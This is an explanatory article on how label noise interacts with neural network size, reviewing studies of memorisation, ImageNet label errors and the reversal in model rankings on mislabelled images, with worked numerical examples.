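# Network size and the memorisation of mislabelled training examples

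## Label noise, network capacity and memorisation

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning model. For example, a photograph of a coyote may be labelled "dog", or a distracted annotator may click "truck" for a frog. Neural networks, the models behind most current image and language systems, can fit such labels, and researchers disagree about whether a network's size affects how many it memorises. The evidence is mixed on whether small networks leave wrong labels unlearned because they lack the capacity to memorise them, partly because there are several kinds of labelling error.

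A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised training, engineers collect examples, label each one, and run them through the network in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent compares the network's outputs with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch. One pass over the whole collection is an epoch, and training usually takes many. Engineers then check the network on a test set of examples not used in training. This procedure uses only the *given label*, the one recorded in the dataset, which may differ from the *true label*, the correct one. When the two differ, the algorithm adjusts the weights to fit the wrong label just as it would a correct one.

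Many wrong labels come from cheap labelling. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) name paid crowd workers and the text surrounding images on web pages as two common sources. They add that some examples are hard even for experts and that attackers can flip labels, and they cite error rates from 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured the error rate of crowd labels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images, with three workers labelling each image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote of the three was wrong 9% of the time. For 40% of the images, at least one of the three labels was wrong.

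### Random and systematic errors

Labelling errors can be random or systematic, and the same dataset often contains both. In CoNLL, annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations in running text. According to *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022), many of its errors look like lapses of attention, but sports teams are also repeatedly labelled as locations instead of organisations. This is presumably because teams often share a name with their city. Language models, which now do some annotation, can also make both kinds of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the sampling step that picks a model's output can produce random errors, while other errors push the labels consistently in one direction.

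*Random label noise* here means wrong labels that nothing about an example predicts. *Systematic label noise* means wrong labels that are partly predictable from the true class or the input. Researchers define this distinction precisely with flip probabilities, the chance that an example with true label *i* is given label *j*. Song and colleagues' survey describes the usual cases. Under uniform noise, every wrong label is equally likely, so with *c* classes and an overall error rate τ, each has probability τ/(*c* − 1). Under class-dependent noise, the probability depends on *i* and *j* but is the same for every image in a class. Under input-dependent noise, it also depends on the image *x* and is written P(given = *j* | true = *i*, *x*).

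The invented figures below show how each kind of label noise would affect the cat photographs in a ten-class dataset. One in five cat photographs is blurred, and in every row 18% of all the cat photographs are mislabelled.

| Kind of noise | Sharp cat labelled dog | Blurred cat labelled dog | Any cat labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Class-dependent | 18% | 18% | 0% |
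| Input-dependent | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Uniform noise is random in the sense above, and the other two kinds are systematic. The rows also differ in whether a wrong label is ever the majority label. With class-dependent noise at this rate, 82% of cats of every description are still labelled "cat", so a network that predicts the most likely label should predict "cat" each time. The annotators' habit would only add some probability to "dog". In the bottom row, "dog" is the majority label for blurred cats, so a network that fits the given labels as well as possible will classify blurred cats as dogs, including those outside the training set.

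Human errors look more like the bottom row. Wei and colleagues found strong class effects, with truck and automobile labels swapped about 25–30% of the time. When they sorted the images of each true class into five clusters by appearance, the flip probabilities varied between clusters, and the difference from artificial class-dependent noise was far beyond chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). After standard training on one worker's label per image, ResNet-34, a common image network, got 85% of clean test images right, 6 points worse than with artificial noise that had the same average flip probabilities. The gap was 9 points on the noisiest set of human labels, but only about 1 point on CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes. Human errors often reduce accuracy more than artificial noise does, but one training method designed for noisy labels did slightly better on the human errors. Most experiments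 on memorisation still use artificial noise because the experimenter can set the error rate and knows every true label.

### Capacity, effective capacity and interpolation

The *capacity* of a network is the range of functions it can represent. It grows with width (the number of units in a layer) and depth (the number of layers). Learning theorists measure it by how flexibly a class of functions can fit data. For two-class problems, the standard measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. The number of weights is only a rough guide to the VC dimension. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give the example of the sine curves sin(α*x*), which have one adjustable parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

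Classical learning theory supports the idea that small networks are safer. If a class of functions has low capacity, then with enough data its training error is probably close to its error on new data, so low training error is unlikely to come merely from fitting chance patterns. But if the capacity is too low, the class also misses real patterns, so a designer following this theory looks for an intermediate size.

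A large network might still behave like a small one, if training only ever finds a few of the functions that its weights could express. Hence the notion of *effective capacity*. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, define it for a learning algorithm *A*, meaning a network together with its training procedure, as the set of functions *h* that *A* can reach on some dataset *D*:

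EC(*A*) = { *h* : there is a *D* such that *h* ∈ *A*(*D*) }.

Longer training can enlarge this set, and so can extra units.

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made it hard to argue that limited effective capacity stops networks from memorising wrong labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so the images held no information about the labels, and trained several standard networks without changing the training settings. The networks reached between 99.3% and 100% accuracy on the training set, but only about 10% on the test set, the level of guessing. When trained on the original labels, one of these networks, a small version of the Inception design, also fitted the training set perfectly and classified about 86% of the test images correctly. On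 ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

They also tried the more realistic case where only some labels are random. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Constraints on training made less difference than one might expect. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels with two common constraints switched on, although a different network, AlexNet, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when training penalised large weights.

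Fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, is called *interpolation*, and Zhang and colleagues proved that it takes few weights. For *n* examples of *d* numbers each, a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any set of outputs. The network first uses *d* weights to project the examples onto a line, which puts the examples in order. Each example then has its own unit, with a threshold just before the example's position and an adjustable output strength. These thresholds and strengths make up the other 2*n* weights. A unit is active only for examples beyond its threshold, so the output for the first example depends on one strength, the output for the second on two, and so on. One can therefore set the strengths in order, choosing each to supply the difference between the desired output and what the earlier units produce. For CIFAR-10 at the image size used in these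 experiments, the total is about 102,000 weights.

The smallest network in the experiment had 1.2 million parameters, or 24 for every training image. The result therefore shows that ordinary networks can memorise an entire dataset of random labels, but it provides little evidence about networks with limited capacity. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, varied width over a factor of 128 and found that fitting random labels requires wider networks as the training set grows. This shows that a network can be too small to interpolate its training data, but not whether it benefits from that limit.

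Interpolation also makes training accuracy uninformative. If even the best possible predictor would disagree with a share *q* of the given labels, an interpolating network still has zero error on its training set. Its error on new examples labelled in the same way is at least *q*, however much data it was trained on. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that classical theory cannot explain why such networks often do well on new data regardless. In newer accounts, training favours simple functions among all those that fit the data, but they judge that no theorem yet connects that kind of simplicity with accuracy on unseen examples.

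### Memorisation and learned error

If a training label is wrong because of a random error, no other example helps to predict it, and the network can reproduce it only by storing something specific to that image. *Memorisation* means fitting a label that the model could not have predicted from the other training examples. A network sometimes has to memorise correct labels too. In *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) stress that models often memorise rare but properly labelled examples, and that this can improve predictions on similar rare cases.

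A network can learn a systematic labelling error as a rule. If annotators label coyotes as dogs, all the coyotes in the training set fit the same rule, and removing any one of them changes nothing. The network will then label a new coyote as a dog. This is a *learned error*, an annotator's error pattern that the network reproduces on examples outside the training set.

Experiments support the first half of this. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained small networks on handwritten digits with random wrong labels and measured how much the predictions revealed about those labels once the true digit was known. This measure rose on the training set as the networks fitted the noise, but stayed near zero on held-out digits with freshly drawn wrong labels. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different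 starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed on new ones, each with growing confidence, so they had not learned a shared rule.

Networks store random labels largely one by one, but not entirely. Attri and Guth found that a network needed fewer passes over each randomly labelled image when the dataset was larger, though they do not know why. This would not happen if the network stored every image in isolation. Labels that look random can also contain a pattern. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every digit a random label that was always wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The networks had learned to avoid the correct label, even on digits they had not seen.

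The best direct evidence on human errors comes from *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024). Lim and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on Wei and colleagues' labels for CIFAR-10, each time leaving out a random part of a pool of correct and incorrect labels. They then calculated each image's memorisation score, which is the difference between how often networks gave the image its recorded label with and without that image in training. For a visible group of wrong human labels, the networks were likely to predict the annotators' mistake whether or not they had trained on it. These images formed tight clusters, such as deer that people had called horses, though Lim and colleagues suspect that some of the deer are really moose. Few artificial errors behaved this way. Many had low memorisation scores because the networks failed to fit them even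 when they were in the training set, so a low score alone does not identify a learned error.

Limited capacity affects random and systematic label errors differently. Each additional random error takes more capacity to memorise, so a network with little to spare will have to leave some out. A systematic error, such as labelling coyotes as dogs, need not take more capacity for a thousand coyotes than for ten. It may even be simpler to learn than the correct labels, since the network no longer has to distinguish the two animals. Limited capacity would prevent a network from learning a systematic error only if the error pattern were harder to represent than the correct one.

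There are three competing views about what protects a model from mislabelled examples. The first is that small size does, because a network without room for the annotators' pattern learns a broader, mostly correct one instead. The main evidence is a comparison of small and large ImageNet classifiers. The second is that how the network is trained matters most. Arpit and colleagues found that networks fit the patterns shared by many examples before they fit noise, and that constraints such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, slow memorisation without much harm to real learning. The third is that large networks cope better because they can store the wrong labels without disturbing what they learned from the right ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this for arithmetic problems with some wrong answers mixed in. Bigger networks kept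 improving on unseen problems after they had fitted every error, though the gains levelled off with some network designs.

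## Evidence that smaller image classifiers resist systematic label errors

The idea that small networks resist annotators' mistakes comes mainly from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They searched ten popular image, text and audio datasets for wrong test labels and estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. They then compared pretrained ImageNet classifiers on only the mislabelled images and found that the usual ranking reversed. The network that did best on the given labels came near the bottom on the corrected ones, and a small network came first. This supports the claim about size less well than it first appears to, because one unusual network accounts for much of the gap and the method of finding mislabelled images probably favoured some networks over others.

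### How the study found wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues looked for label errors in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing because the official test labels are not public. Checking all 50,000 images by hand would have been expensive, so they used a method called confident learning to shortlist images for which a network predicted a different label with high confidence.

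The method starts with the network's class probabilities for images outside its training data. The threshold for each class *j* is the average probability of *j* over all images labelled *j*. An image with some other label counts as a probable *j* if its probability for *j* reaches that threshold. For example, if the threshold for "tiger" is 0.8, an image labelled "cheetah" that gets 0.9 for "tiger" counts as a mislabelled tiger. If an image passes several thresholds, the method chooses the class with the highest probability.

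Counting every pair of classes in this way gives an estimate of how often each true label receives each given label, and so of the overall error rate ρ. In a set of *n* images, the method then flags the ρ*n* images with the lowest margin:

margin = *p*(given label) − highest *p* of any other label.

For ImageNet, a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, flagged 5,440 images. Human errors do not quite fit the method's assumption of class-dependent noise, but this matters less here because people checked the flagged images afterwards.

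Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged image. They saw it beside clear examples of the class it was labelled as and the class the network preferred, and chose one, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it alone. By this rule, 2,916 of the flagged images were mislabelled, or 5.8% of the validation set, and the other 2,524 were correctly labelled. For 1,428 of the errors, a majority chose the network's alternative. The researchers call these images correctable and base their comparison of networks on them. For the remaining errors, a majority chose both labels (597 images) or neither (293), or there was no majority (598).

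### The reversal on correctable images

*Original accuracy* is the share of a network's predictions that match the given labels. *Corrected accuracy* uses labels that people have checked, and leaves out images for which they could not agree on a single answer. Over the whole validation set, 34 pretrained networks ranked almost the same on both measures.

The ranking changed drastically on the 1,428 correctable images alone. NASNet-large fell from 1st place on the given labels to 29th on the corrected ones, and Xception fell from 2nd to 24th. ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The table shows some of these networks, with their accuracy on the whole validation set taken from an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Keras and PyTorch Pre-Trained Models* (Northcutt, 2019). PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that each distribute trained copies of common networks.

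| Network | Whole set, original accuracy | Correctable images, original accuracy | Correctable images, corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 68.4% | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-34 (PyTorch) | 72.3% | 13.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 75.1% | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 (PyTorch) | 77.6% | 15.3% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 70.4% | 14.9% | 66.8% |
| NASNet-mobile (Keras) | 71.6% | 14.2% | 69.4% |
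| NASNet-large (Keras) | 80.8% | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 54.5% | 11.1% | 59.0% |

The middle column of accuracies measures learned error most directly, since none of these images was in the training set. If the wrong labels were random, a network would match only about one in a thousand. NASNet-large matched almost one in five, so many of the errors must follow a pattern that networks can learn from other images.

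The reversal also appeared when more than a bare majority of workers agreed on the correction, both on the 960 images where at least four of the five agreed and on the 468 where all five did. It disappeared when a network was counted as correct if the corrected label was among its top five guesses. NASNet-large scored 96.6% on that measure, so it usually ranked the corrected label highly even when its first choice was wrong.

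Northcutt and colleagues found a similar reversal among 13 networks on CIFAR-10. VGG-11 got 67% of the images with corrected labels right, while the deeper VGG-19 got only 39%. Within the VGG and ResNet families, no deeper network beat a shallower one. However, the workers had corrected the labels of only 18 images, so VGG-11 got just five more right than VGG-19. MobileNet v2, which is small enough for phones, had the lowest score of the 13 networks.

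### How common must such images be?

Correctable images make up 2.9% of the ImageNet test set after images without an agreed label are removed. Northcutt and colleagues call this share the noise prevalence, *N*. To find how high *N* must be for a smaller network to become the better choice overall, they raised it by randomly removing correctly labelled images.

The crossing point follows from a weighted average. Suppose the larger network leads by *b* percentage points on correctly labelled images and trails by *c* points on correctable ones. Its overall lead in corrected accuracy is

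(1 − *N*)*b* − *Nc*,

which reaches zero at *N* = *b*/(*b* + *c*). The ranking flips early only if the larger network's lead on ordinary images is small compared with its deficit on the mislabelled ones.

Northcutt and colleagues report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 at a noise prevalence of 9%, which they describe as an increase of just 6%. The increase is in percentage points, so correctable images would have to become three times as common. Their accuracy figures for the PyTorch copy of ResNet-50 do not fit a crossing at 9%. This copy trails ResNet-18 by 8.7 points on the correctable images and leads by 6.7 points on the whole validation set, which is a close stand-in for *b*. With these values, the formula gives a crossing at about 44%. For the networks to cross at 9%, ResNet-50's lead would have to be only 0.9 points.

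The Keras copy of ResNet-50 fits the published figure much better. It leads ResNet-18 by about 2 points overall and trails by 15.6 points on the correctable images, so the two models' accuracies cross at about 11%. Part of the 2-point lead comes from matching wrong labels, since the Keras copy matches the given label 8.3 points more often than ResNet-18 on the correctable images. If the same holds for the images without an agreed label, its lead on correctly labelled images is about 1.6 points and the crossing falls to 9%. The published figure therefore very probably comes from comparing a PyTorch ResNet-18 with a Keras ResNet-50.

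This matters because the Keras copy is the weaker one. Northcutt had already found that Keras networks usually scored below their advertised accuracy. Of the two PyTorch networks, ResNet-50 is the better choice until about 44% of the images have correctable label errors. The figure for NASNet-large against ResNet-18 is also about 44%. Both figures are above the highest error rate in Song and colleagues' survey, which counted errors of every kind. For CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues report that VGG-11 overtakes VGG-19 when the share of images with correctable errors rises by 5 points, but *c* in that comparison is the five-image gap.

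The simulation also varies only the mix of test images; the networks all learned from ImageNet's ordinary training labels. The crossing point is therefore the share of test images that must be of the kind annotators get wrong before a smaller network outperforms a larger one. It does not predict what would happen if 9% or 44% of the training labels were wrong.

### Whether the ranking follows size

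Corrected accuracy does not fall steadily as networks grow, although it should if size explained the reversal. ResNet-18 beats every other network by at least 8.7 points, but the differences among the rest are much smaller. Accuracy falls by about 2 points from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152, though ResNet-50 does better than ResNet-34. In the plain VGG family, accuracy rises with depth, from 70.4% for VGG-11 to 72.3% for VGG-19. The three least accurate networks are AlexNet, the oldest in the comparison, and two versions of SqueezeNet, which was designed to be very small.

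The software library also makes a difference. PyTorch networks fill the top twelve places, and the two copies of ResNet-50 are 6.9 points apart despite having the same capacity. NASNet-large and Xception were tested only in Keras, so the headline comparison between NASNet-large and ResNet-18 involves a difference in library as well as size. Comparing NASNet-mobile with NASNet-large is fairer because both are from Keras, and there the smaller network leads by 3.1 points. With 1,428 images, the sampling error on each accuracy is a little over one point.

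The rate at which networks repeat the annotators' mistake follows size more closely. It rises from 13.2% to 15.3% between ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, and from 14.2% to 19.6% between the two NASNets. Size may therefore have a real effect, but of a few percentage points rather than the 16 between ResNet-18 and NASNet-large.

### How a network chose the test images

Another problem is that the test images were selected because a network disagreed with their labels. Two equally good networks, X and Y, could each have independently learned the annotators' mistake on half of all mislabelled images. If X selects the images, an image enters the test only when X rejects the given label. X then never repeats the annotators' mistake on the test images, while Y repeats it half the time, so X looks far more resistant. The result reverses if Y selects them. Critics do not seem to have raised this objection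 to the study in print, but the published numbers give it some support.

If the PyTorch ResNet-50 had flagged the images, its accuracy on the correctable ones would be 0% with the original labels and 100% with the corrected labels. It misclassifies about 12,500 validation images, so the 5,440 with its lowest margins would all be ones where it ranks another label above the original, and that label is the only replacement the workers could choose. Neither copy of ResNet-50 in the comparison comes close to these accuracies, so the flagging network must have differed from both. Northcutt and colleagues generally trained their flagging networks further on parts of the test set, which could explain the difference. ResNet-18 comes closest, with 6.5% and 82.4%. It is unclear why, since Northcutt and colleagues name only a ResNet-50 for flagging, but the resemblance is a further reason to distrust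 ResNet-18's first place.

More recent measurements suggest that this kind of selection can hide many of the errors that networks learn. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied benchmarks made of images that classifiers get wrong, using a complete re-labelling of ImageNet's validation set as the truth. A ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all images. These figures support using a network's disagreements to find errors, but they also imply that the ResNet-50 repeated nearly 40% of the wrong labels. On Northcutt and colleagues' correctable images, the two copies of ResNet-50 repeated only 14–15%. The two studies define a wrong label differently, but a gap this large suggests that the flagging step removed many of the errors that such networks had learned.

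The selection favours networks whose predictions resemble those of the network that did the flagging, not necessarily small networks. The ImageNet ranking roughly fits this, with ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets of middling accuracy at the top and both the strongest and the weakest networks near the bottom. The CIFAR-10 ranking fits less well, because a VGG network did the flagging there but VGG-16 and VGG-19 ranked only 8th and 11th of 13.

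Northcutt and colleagues also ran a slower review that bears on the objection. The three of them and an experienced labeller examined 934 flagged ImageNet images and 1,000 unflagged ones, spending about 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' five. They found label problems in 16% of the unflagged images, which raises the estimated error rate for the whole set to nearly 20%. Most of these images showed both classes, but 3.2% of the unflagged images had correctable errors. At that rate, the 44,560 unflagged images would contain about 1,400 correctable errors, roughly as many as the study had found. Nobody knows how small and large networks compare on these missed errors.

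The expert reviewers also disagreed with some of the corrections. The workers had marked 205 of the 934 flagged images as correctable and the reviewers only 165, so the reviewers must have rejected at least 40 of the workers' corrections. In one case, the workers changed the label from "tick" to the network's suggestion, "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider, which is neither. A network that makes the same mistake as the flagging network is scored as correct on such an image. If the original label was right, a network that predicts it is scored as wrong, which probably hurts the more accurate networks most.

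### Re-labelled versions of ImageNet

A better test would use images that no single classifier had chosen. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, came closer to such a test a year earlier. They used six models, chosen from 19, to propose labels for every validation image. Five crowd workers then judged each proposal, and an image could have several correct labels. With these labels, larger networks still scored higher than smaller ones of the same design. NASNet-large scored 87.6% and NASNet-mobile 81.2%, while ResNet-152 scored 84.8% and ResNet-50 82.9%.

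The new labels shrank the gaps between models. NASNet-large's lead over its mobile version was 8.7 points on the original labels and 6.4 on the new ones. Among the less accurate half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 extra points on the new labels, compared with 0.51 among the more accurate half. So recent models have improved partly by matching the original annotators more closely. The re-labelling may understate this effect, because the workers did not see images where all six models agreed with the original label, so any error that all six had learned would have remained.

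Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-labelled the whole validation set from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that stands out at first sight. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of images that show no ImageNet class. Of the mislabelled images, 2,763 contain a single ImageNet class. These were much harder to classify than the earlier correctable set. EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, got only 36% of them right. The far weaker AlexNet had scored 59% on the correctable set, more than it scores on ImageNet as a whole. The difference makes sense if the correctable set consists mostly of images that an ordinary network can already recognise.

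The closest comparison of sizes in this work is between two versions of SigLIP 2, a model that learns from images paired with text. On the mislabelled images, the standard version scored 43.0% and the larger "giant" version 42.6%, a difference of about ten images. On correctly labelled single-class images, the giant version led by 0.7 points. By the crossover formula, the smaller version would be the better choice only if more than about 65% of images were mislabelled. But both models are far larger than ResNet-18, and neither learned mainly from ImageNet's labels, so this is weak evidence about small networks trained on the annotators' errors. The same comparison within the ResNet family would be much more informative.

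How a model learned seems to matter more than its size. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study covering 625 classes, compared 13 models on 1,894 single-class images with wrong labels. EVA-02, which ranked first on the original labels, fell to 12th. InternVL3.5, a language model that also takes images, rose from 11th to first. It has 38 billion parameters, far more than EVA-02. The reversal is much like the one Northcutt and colleagues found, but with a larger model on top. The models that did worst relative to their usual rank were those that had relied most on ImageNet's training labels.

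This comparison has its own selection problem because the annotators saw a model's suggestions as they worked. In the full re-labelling, the suggestions came from OpenCLIP, which, like SigLIP, learns from images and their captions. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that such suggestions may influence annotators. That influence could favour models of the same kind. It would not explain why the supervised models did so much worse on mislabelled images than on correctly labelled ones, but it may exaggerate the gap between them and the other models.

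Guo's work gives a rough check on the warning that a little extra label noise would make people choose the wrong model. It uses ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a caption-trained model called CLIP failed to classify in any of 324 crops. About a third of the ImageNet images in it have no correct label. Guo re-scored 103 classifiers on those that do contain an ImageNet class, of which about 22% had only wrong labels. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between old and new scores, and no top-ten model moved more than two places. The best model lost 13% of its original successes because they matched classes that were not in the image, but it made up for this on images where it had been right and the annotators wrong. The images were selected because CLIP failed on them, so they are not a neutral sample either, but at this error rate the ranking on the original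 labels was still a good guide.

### What could cause a real difference

Northcutt and colleagues list several possible causes for the reversal. Large networks may fit the wrong labels in the training set, or they may be more sensitive to the shift between the labels they learned from and the corrected ones. Researchers may also have tuned recent designs on the validation set, and so fitted its wrong labels indirectly. Northcutt and colleagues find it intuitive that a network with less capacity would reproduce the annotators' error patterns less closely, and they cite Arpit and colleagues and Harutyunyan and colleagues as precedents. But they say their study does not separate the possible causes.

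Beyer and colleagues provide some evidence that wrong training labels matter. They used a large network to find training images whose labels it would not have predicted, removed these images (about 10% of the set), and retrained three ResNets on the rest. The table shows the scores of the smallest and largest ResNets on the new validation labels.

| Network | Original training set, 90 epochs | Original training set, 900 epochs | Cleaned training set, 900 epochs |
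|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.5% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.1% | 82.3% | 84.4% |

ResNet-152 lost 1.8 points after very long training on the original set, and ResNet-50 lost 0.9. Cleaning the training set raised each network's score by slightly more than it had lost. That is the pattern to expect if larger networks fit more of the wrong labels when trained for long enough. Yet ResNet-152 scored higher than ResNet-50 in every column, even after 900 epochs on the original labels. The cleaning also removed some images that were difficult rather than mislabelled, so not all of the improvement comes from removing errors.

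Networks also appear to learn annotators' labelling habits. Many ImageNet photographs show several classes, but the label names only one. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a perfect classifier would match that label if it picked one of the correct labels at random. For photographs labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor and a keyboard, it would match about 30% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, matched 71%, and the much older VGG-16 matched 60%. Both had learned which object the annotators tended to name, and across the 253 most ambiguous classes the best recent models did this more than older ones. The labels in these photographs are not wrong, but a network that can learn this habit can presumably learn an annotator's errors too. Either training or tuning could produce the effect, since the training and validation labels came from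 the same process.

Kisel and colleagues tested the image model DINOv3 with and without ImageNet's training labels. One version classified each image by finding the most similar ImageNet training images and copying their labels, and it got 27% of the mislabelled images right. A smaller version, which instead matched images to the names of the classes, got 36%. On the full set with its original labels, the version that copied training labels scored 3 points higher. The smaller model did better on the mislabelled images, as Northcutt and colleagues would predict, but it also did not use the annotators' labels, which could explain the result instead.

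## How a small network can average out an error pattern that a large one learns

A small network could avoid learning a systematic labelling error if it cannot separate the mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones that resemble them. It then has to give both groups the same answer, and training pushes it towards the label that is more common across the two. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of coyotes, 200 of them taken in snow. Annotators mistake most of the coyotes in snow, and a few of the others, for huskies and label them "dog".

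| | Labelled coyote | Labelled dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No snow | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| All photographs | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

A network too small to treat snow separately can only use the bottom row. It does best by answering "coyote" for every photograph, which matches 760 of the given labels and all 1,000 true ones. A larger network can treat snow separately, so it answers "dog" in snow and "coyote" elsewhere, which matches 160 + 720 = 880 given labels but only 800 true ones. Its original accuracy is 12 points higher than the small network's, and its corrected accuracy is 20 points lower. Northcutt and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on ImageNet's correctable images.

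Training pushes the larger network towards this answer. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. A network that gives "coyote" 76% on every photograph has a cross-entropy of 0.55. A network that gives "coyote" 20% in snow and 90% elsewhere has a lower one, 0.36.

The larger network has learned the error as a rule, so it will also label new coyotes in snow as dogs. A network with still more capacity could also memorise the 120 labels that break this rule. Of these, 80 are wrong and 40 are correct "coyote" labels for animals in snow, which are now exceptions to the rule.

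### When extra capacity does harm

The example depends on wrong labels outnumbering correct ones in the snow. To see why, suppose that each image *x* has one definite true class *k*, and that a model has fitted the given labels perfectly, in the sense that its probabilities equal the actual frequencies of the labels on images like *x*. The model predicts the most frequent label. This is the true class if

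P(given = *k* | true = *k*, *x*) > P(given = *j* | true = *k*, *x*) for every other class *j*.

This is the local-majority condition, although the correct label only has to be the most frequent one, even if its share is below 50%. The number of errors it allows depends on how they are distributed among the wrong classes. If all the errors on such images give the same wrong label, the condition holds as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. If there are ten classes and the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, it holds as long as fewer than 90% are wrong.

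In the example, the condition holds for images without snow, where 10% of the labels are wrong, but not for images with snow, where 80% are wrong. If the annotators had mislabelled only 80 of the 200 snowy coyotes, the larger network would still have predicted "coyote" for them, but with less confidence. For a model that fits the label frequencies, extra capacity does harm only where a wrong label is locally the most common one.

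A smaller network merges groups of images that a larger one would keep apart, and the error rate in the merged group is the weighted average of the rates in its parts. If a share *s* of the coyotes were in snow, the error rate over all coyotes would be

0.8*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*),

which passes 50% when *s* reaches 4/7, or about 57%. Above that point, the small network does worse than the large one. With 600 coyotes in snow, 520 of the 1,000 labels would be "dog", so the small network would answer "dog" every time and get every coyote wrong. The larger network would still get the 400 coyotes without snow right. Averaging protects a network only if the mislabelled images are merged with enough correctly labelled ones. Otherwise it spreads the error to images that the annotators mostly got right.

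Averaging over a class fails when its most common label is wrong, as sometimes happens with human labels. Wei and colleagues also collected one human label for each training image in CIFAR-100, and 40% of these labels differed from the official ones. The most common human label was wrong for pine trees, shrews and streetcars. A network that treated all pine trees alike would therefore learn the error, and could avoid it only by merging them with a better-labelled group. Not all of the disagreements are mistakes. Several CIFAR-100 photographs show a man holding a flatfish, and workers tended to choose "man" where the official label is "flatfish". This probably helps explain why they used "man" at least 750 times, although the official labels use it only 500 times.

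The condition also assumes unlimited data. In a small group of images, wrong labels can be in the majority by chance. If each label has a 24% chance of being wrong, a group of five images has a wrong majority about 9% of the time, and a single image is wrong 24% of the time. A network that can distinguish smaller groups will therefore learn more wrong answers, even when the errors are random. Memorisation is the extreme case, in which every image is its own group.

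Labelling errors in one direction can also change the best answer for ambiguous images, even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose that a blurred photograph shows a coyote with probability η and otherwise a dog, and that annotators label a fifth of coyotes "dog" but never label a dog "coyote". The label is then "coyote" with probability 0.8η, which exceeds one half only if η is above 62.5%. For photographs where η is between 50% and 62.5%, a model that fits the labels perfectly answers "dog" even though the photograph more likely shows a coyote. If annotators also labelled a fifth of dogs "coyote", the probability of the label "coyote" would be 0.8η + 0.2(1 − η), which exceeds one half whenever η does, so the best answer would stay the same.

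### Limited capacity also removes correct exceptions

Now suppose the annotators were right. The 1,000 photographs show animals that look like coyotes, but the 240 labelled "dog" are dogs, and 160 of them are huskies in snow. The labels are the same as before, so the two networks give the same answers, but this time the small network is right on 760 photographs and the larger one on 880.

If snow is the only cue that a network can use, no training procedure based on these images and labels could select the small network's answer in one case and the large network's in the other without more information, such as a sample of labels that experts had checked. Real photographs contain other differences between huskies and coyotes, but a network needs capacity to use those too. Limiting capacity removes fine distinctions from what a network learns, whether those distinctions are annotators' mistakes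 or facts about the animals.

The limit helps overall only if enough of the fine patterns in a dataset are wrong. The larger network gets 200 more photographs wrong than the small one when the snow pattern is an error, and 120 more right when it is true. If a dataset were full of such patterns, the larger network would make more mistakes overall only if more than 37.5% of the patterns were errors. The exact figure depends on the invented numbers, but in a reasonably well-labelled dataset most patterns are presumably true. That would explain why larger networks can do worse on a selected set of mislabelled images and still do better on the whole test set, even after its labels are corrected.

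### How training makes small models lose rare patterns

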